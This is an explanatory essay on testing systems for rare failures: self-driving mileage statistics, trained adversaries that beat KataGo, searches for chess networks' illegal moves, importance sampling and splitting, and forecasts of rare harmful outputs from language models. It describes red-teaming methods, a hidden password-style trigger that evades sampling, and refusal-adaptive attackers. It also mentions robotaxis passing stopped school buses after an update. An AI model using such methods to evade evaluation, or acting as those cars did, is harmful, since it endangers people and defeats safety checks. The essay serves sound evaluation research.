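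*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

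Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20 per cent, evaluators would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are common enough to make testing practical. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than theirs.

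In an email quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini points out that this reasoning assumes the system and its use stay the same. Robotaxi companies often change their software, and strictly speaking the count of miles should restart with each new version. In practice, the earlier miles are still some evidence about the new version, because most of the software is unchanged. But Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses after an update, so a good record with one version doesn't guarantee that the next will be safe.

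Test miles also reveal little about rare conditions. If one mile in a million is flooded, 275 million miles include about 275 flooded ones. A fleet that drives those 275 miles without a death has shown only that its death rate on flooded roads is below about 1 per cent per mile, a million times the overall human rate.

### Training an attacker against a Go program

A plain test mostly covers situations the system handles well. It is more efficient to treat the search for failures as an optimisation problem and train a second learner to find situations where the system fails.

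In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a board, and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It couldn't see the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position to help predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started it against early versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

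The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. It led KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, then passed as well, which ended the game. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second attacker, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. With ten million steps, each move would take over an hour on a fast home computer, and KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

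The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go, so it must be exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

At every turn, KataGo estimates its probability of winning. In the games it lost to the attacker, this estimate was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before the capture. In some games it swung wildly before settling. A user who relied on it would usually have had no warning until the ring was lost. KataGo's network was trained to predict the winner of games against itself, so 99 per cent may have been about right against an opponent with the same blind spot, but it was badly wrong against the attacker.

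Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but the researchers know of nobody who had exploited either flaw before. This is good evidence that a trained attacker can find failures that users miss in years of ordinary use.

### Defences that stop only the known attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The attacker's win rate fell steadily, and the attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used 32 search steps per move. But after further training against the newer versions, the attacker won 47 per cent of games even when KataGo used 4,096 steps per move.

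Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first continued the training on ring positions that KataGo's developers had begun. The original attacker never beat the resulting program, but after retraining with 8 per cent of the computation used for the defence, it won 92 per cent of games. Another attacker found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

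KataGo and the attacker then trained in turn for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but the ninth attacker still won 42 per cent of games against it when it used 65,536 search steps. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the final version's computation, won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096. So the training made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply.

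The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, and its developer had suggested that this might make such networks judge large groups badly. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a transformer instead. It lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained attacker, even at 65,536 steps, so the patches are unlikely to explain the weakness. The researchers now suspect training by self-play, because the program doesn't learn to defend a ring if its opponent never attacks one.

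Learning to resist a fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The researchers think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, and a human who can defend against one can defend against the others almost as easily. KataGo's repairs were much narrower, a little like Waymo's first fix for school buses.

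### When a search finds too little

A search can also miss failures because it is weak. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) compared several kinds of search on 24 small networks trained on records of chess games. Each search could play only legal moves, and it succeeded if the network replied with an illegal one. On ordinary test games, 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of moves were legal for the networks with the most training data.

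The table shows how often it succeeded in 1,000 games against two of these networks, one trained on random games and one on games between people.

| How the attacker chose its move | Network trained on 10 million random games | Network trained on 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| The network gives an illegal reply the highest probability | 97% | 39% |
| At random | 67% | 11% |
| A probe reads the board least accurately from the network | 54% | 6% |
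| The network considers the move least likely | 52% | 7% |

Two of the three deliberate searches did worse than random play. Balogh and Jelasity found that the networks' moves had little to do with the board that the probe could read. This undercut the probe search, which was based on the expectation that a network that has lost track of the board should make illegal moves. Evaluators who used only the probe search would have greatly overrated both networks.

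The success rate also depended on the starting position. Each of these games began with ten moves from the network's own training data. When games began instead with 30 random moves by each player, the best search succeeded against the network trained on human games 86 per cent of the time, up from 39 per cent. Random play succeeded in 50 per cent of games. The network had apparently looked reliable because its moves kept leading games back to familiar positions.

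The searches also found that many networks suddenly became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves. No training game was longer than that, and short tests could not have found the failure.

### From finding failures to estimating their frequency

These success rates don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. An attacker may reach a position that would not come up naturally in a billion games. This matters less when other people can choose the situations, because anyone who learns the trick can make the rare position common. But natural hazards, such as wind acting on a robot, are not chosen to exploit its weaknesses, so it is essential to know how often they cause failures.

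Engineers have long used searches that take likelihood into account. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, and searches for a likely sequence that ends in a failure. Uesato and others worked on finding rare failures in simulated driving in 2018. A likely path to failure is more useful than an implausible one, but estimating the total probability of failure requires accounting for every path.

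Importance sampling does this by oversampling dangerous situations and correcting for it, as Frank and colleagues did for learning. If $p(x)$ is the true probability of situation $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation, then

$$P(\text{failure})=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[x\text{ leads to failure}]\right]$$

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

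Suppose ice covers the bridge on one crossing in 1,000 and causes an accident on one icy crossing in ten, while dry crossings are always safe. The chance of an accident on any given crossing is then one in 10,000, and 1,000 ordinary simulations have a 90 per cent chance of containing no accident. If the evaluators put ice in half of the simulations, they will see about 50 accidents. Each one counts as $0.001/0.5=0.002$ of an accident, so the estimate is $50\times0.002/1{,}000$, or one in 10,000. Its typical error is about 14 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need more than 500,000 runs to be as accurate.

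The correction requires the true frequency of ice. Evaluators who believed that ice occurs on one crossing in 10,000 would estimate a hazard of one in 100,000, and the estimate would look just as precise.

### Rare outputs of language models

Evaluators may not know which inputs cause a language model's rare failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this into a test problem called low-probability estimation. They fed random text from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of computer code, to three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction.

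The researchers chose tokens for which this happened with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. (An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are rough.)

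Two of the methods used importance sampling, looking for changes to the input that made the target token more likely and sampling such inputs more often. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The simpler of these assumed that the target token's distance from the top prediction was normally distributed, and used the far tail to estimate how likely the token was. Risk models that made a similar assumption had made the losses of August 2007 seem impossible.

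The more elaborate method split the activity on each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs. For the bridge, the equivalent would be to record the load and temperature on 1,000 crossings, then pair every load with every temperature. This gives a million combinations, including some with a heavy load and extreme cold that never occurred together in the recorded crossings. The method works if load and temperature are independent, but it underestimates the danger if heavy loads mostly travel in winter.

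Importance sampling generally gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1$$

which is zero when the estimate is exact. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, while one ten times too high costs 1.4. This suits safety work, where it is usually worse to underestimate a danger.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation, even though it did worse than importance sampling, because importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the rare output. If only an unguessable password triggers that output, importance sampling will find nothing and estimate a probability of zero. Extrapolation works from the model's internal activity, so it might still detect that the output is possible, though these experiments did not show this.

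### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

Another way to reach a rare event is to divide the path to it into stages. If a quantity must pass the levels $L_1,L_2,\dots,L_K$ in turn, then

$$P(\text{reaches }L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{reaches }L_k\mid\text{reached }L_{k-1})$$

where $L_0$ is the starting level. Each factor can be large enough to measure even when the product is tiny.

Suppose the bridge floods if the river rises by 6 metres, which happens in one simulated storm in a million. The evaluators start with 1,000 storms, and in about 100 of them the river rises by 1 metre. They save each of these simulations at that moment, discard the other 900, and make copies of the saved ones until they have 1,000 again. The copies continue with different random weather, and in about 100 of them the river reaches 2 metres. After six rounds, the evaluators multiply the six measured fractions.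 If each is exactly one tenth, the result is

$$0.1^6=0.000001$$

This takes 6,000 simulations, most of which cover only part of a storm. Under ideal conditions, the typical error is about 23 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need about 18.5 million storms to reach the same precision, and 6,000 ordinary storms would have a 0.6 per cent chance of including at least one flood.

The method relies on the river rising gradually. Suppose a dam upstream also bursts in one storm in 100,000 and raises the river by 6 metres at once. The true probability of a flood is now about 11 in a million. But there is a 94 per cent chance that none of the 6,000 simulations will include a burst, in which case the evaluators will still report about one in a million.

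*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the problem Wu and Hilton set, with the same range of probabilities. The levels measure how close the target token is to becoming the top prediction. The method works on the numbers inside the model just before its output, so it never needs to find an actual input. At each level it keeps the sets of numbers that come closest, copies them, and changes the copies slightly at random while keeping them plausible. It measures plausibility with a distribution fitted to the model's activity on ordinary inputs, so the estimate will be wrong if the tails of that distribution are wrong.

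When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could do better, because it tends to estimate too high. So the best method depends on whether overestimating or underestimating the risk is worse for the user.

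Parulekar and Liu also changed how such methods are scored. Wu and Hilton's score gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often produced for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice because they are what the method is supposed to find. The new score gives zero a large but finite penalty and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. All of these results come from very small models and single tokens, so they don't show that the methods would work for complicated behaviour in a commercial model.

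### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies commercial models. A company may test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send billions. The 3/n rule uses only the number of failures in the test, but Jones and colleagues also measure how close each request came to causing a failure.

The elicitation probability is the probability that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour. A request that a model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, although a single trial would almost certainly show a refusal. If a million requests each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is still 63 per cent.

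Most of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Based on the theory of extreme values, the forecast assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and under this law it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast is therefore that one request in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2 per cent, and one in 100,000 has one above $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7 per cent. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would very probably have shown no failures.

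The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests rather than using only the top ten.

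Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten can distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but they leave a wide range of unclear cases in between. In most experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is easier to measure than whether a free response would help someone cause harm. The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kind of requests as the test contains, and an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals would send different ones.

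### Heatwaves and storms that have not happened yet

*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) combines splitting with a learned model to study week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest in PlaSim, a relatively simple physics-based climate model. Splitting needs a rule for choosing which simulations to copy, and the current temperature is a poor guide to a heatwave weeks later, unlike the river's height in the flood example. The team therefore trained a fast AI weather model on 100 years of PlaSim's output and copied the simulations with the hottest forecasts, while PlaSim still calculated the weather in each simulation.

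With 400 simulations, the method accurately estimated the intensity of heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years. The same number of ordinary simulations gave accurate estimates only for heatwaves that occur about once in 50 years or more often. Splitting by present temperature gave estimates that levelled off beyond about once in 100 years, which falsely suggested that heatwaves could get no hotter. The new method reduced the computation needed by a factor of up to about 100, though on one measure the reduction for the rarest French heatwaves was only tenfold.

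The researchers checked these results against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim summers. A heatwave that occurs once in 50,000 years appears about once in that set, so the comparison is weakest for the most extreme events.

Running the AI model alone 50,000 times gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. The model was still useful for choosing which simulations to copy, because poor choices make the method less efficient but don't bias the final estimate. A learned model can therefore help find extremes that it can't predict reliably, provided that a better model is used to estimate their frequency.

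Hakim and Agrawal searched for an extreme storm directly. They started with the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022 and changed it in 1,000 small steps. At each step, they calculated which changes would most reduce the forecast air pressure two days later at a point off the US coast, near where Hurricane Sandy came ashore in 2012. A penalty kept the total change small. In the resulting forecast, Fiona turned sharply west, as Sandy had, and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the forecast without the changes and 940 hPa at Sandy's lowest.

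The search also showed that the storm became so strong mostly because of how the hurricane merged with a trough of low pressure to its west. Changing only the hurricane had little effect on its strength, while changing only the surrounding weather produced a storm of 954 hPa.

This shows that the weather-prediction model can produce such a storm, but not how probable the storm is. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything like it. Its strength also depended on a penalty the researchers chose freely. A penalty ten times as large gave 950 hPa, and no penalty gave 896 hPa. The model's grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and Hakim and Agrawal don't know how much this matters. When they ran the altered weather through a version of the model with a finer grid, the storm was somewhat weaker, at 929 hPa.

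### What the simulator leaves out

Methods that use a simulator can find and count only the failures the simulator can produce. If the simulator contains no ice, a search will never find an accident caused by ice. If a crossing has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident in the simulator, splitting will estimate that figure quickly and precisely, even if the true chance is one in 1,000. More computing power will make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Evaluators who test a robot in the simulator that trained it are especially likely to miss its errors, because the robot's world model has the same omissions as the simulator.

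Lancelin and colleagues say explicitly that their results concern heatwaves in PlaSim and don't address how well PlaSim's extremes match those of the real world. Evaluators of language models can test the actual system, but they still have to assume which inputs it will receive. Go and chess largely avoid the problem because their rules fully define the game, although the chess networks did much worse from unfamiliar starting positions.

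Real trials can correct a simulator, but they have the same limits as plain testing. If one in 1,000 crossings actually causes an accident, it takes about 3,000 real crossings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an accident that would prove the simulator wrong.

### What each kind of result proves

Finding one failure proves that the system can fail, and other people can check the failure by reproducing it. The Go attacker disproved the idea that KataGo was safe against weak players, regardless of how many games KataGo had won before. A failure found in a simulator is weaker evidence until someone reproduces it in reality, because the optimiser may have exploited an error in the simulator instead of one in the system. Even a real failure doesn't show how often the system fails, so it isn't enough to decide whether the robot should cross.

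An estimated rate can settle that question, since the robot should stay at home if the hazard is above one in 5,000. But the rate applies only to the situations the evaluators sampled, in the proportions they assumed, and the statistical error they report does not include mistakes in those assumptions. An estimate of one in a million with a reported error of 23 per cent may therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, as in the dam case.

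The value of finding no failures depends on how the evaluators looked. If $n$ plain trials under real conditions produce no failures, evaluators can use the 3/n limit for as long as the system and the conditions stay the same. A search that finds no failures gives no such limit. KataGo went 50 games without losing to the original attacker, but the attacker beat it again after retraining. Evaluators can measure how good a search is by planting known faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the search finds. A search that finds 19 out of 20 is probably good at finding faults of that kind, but the system may have other kinds that nobody thought to plant.
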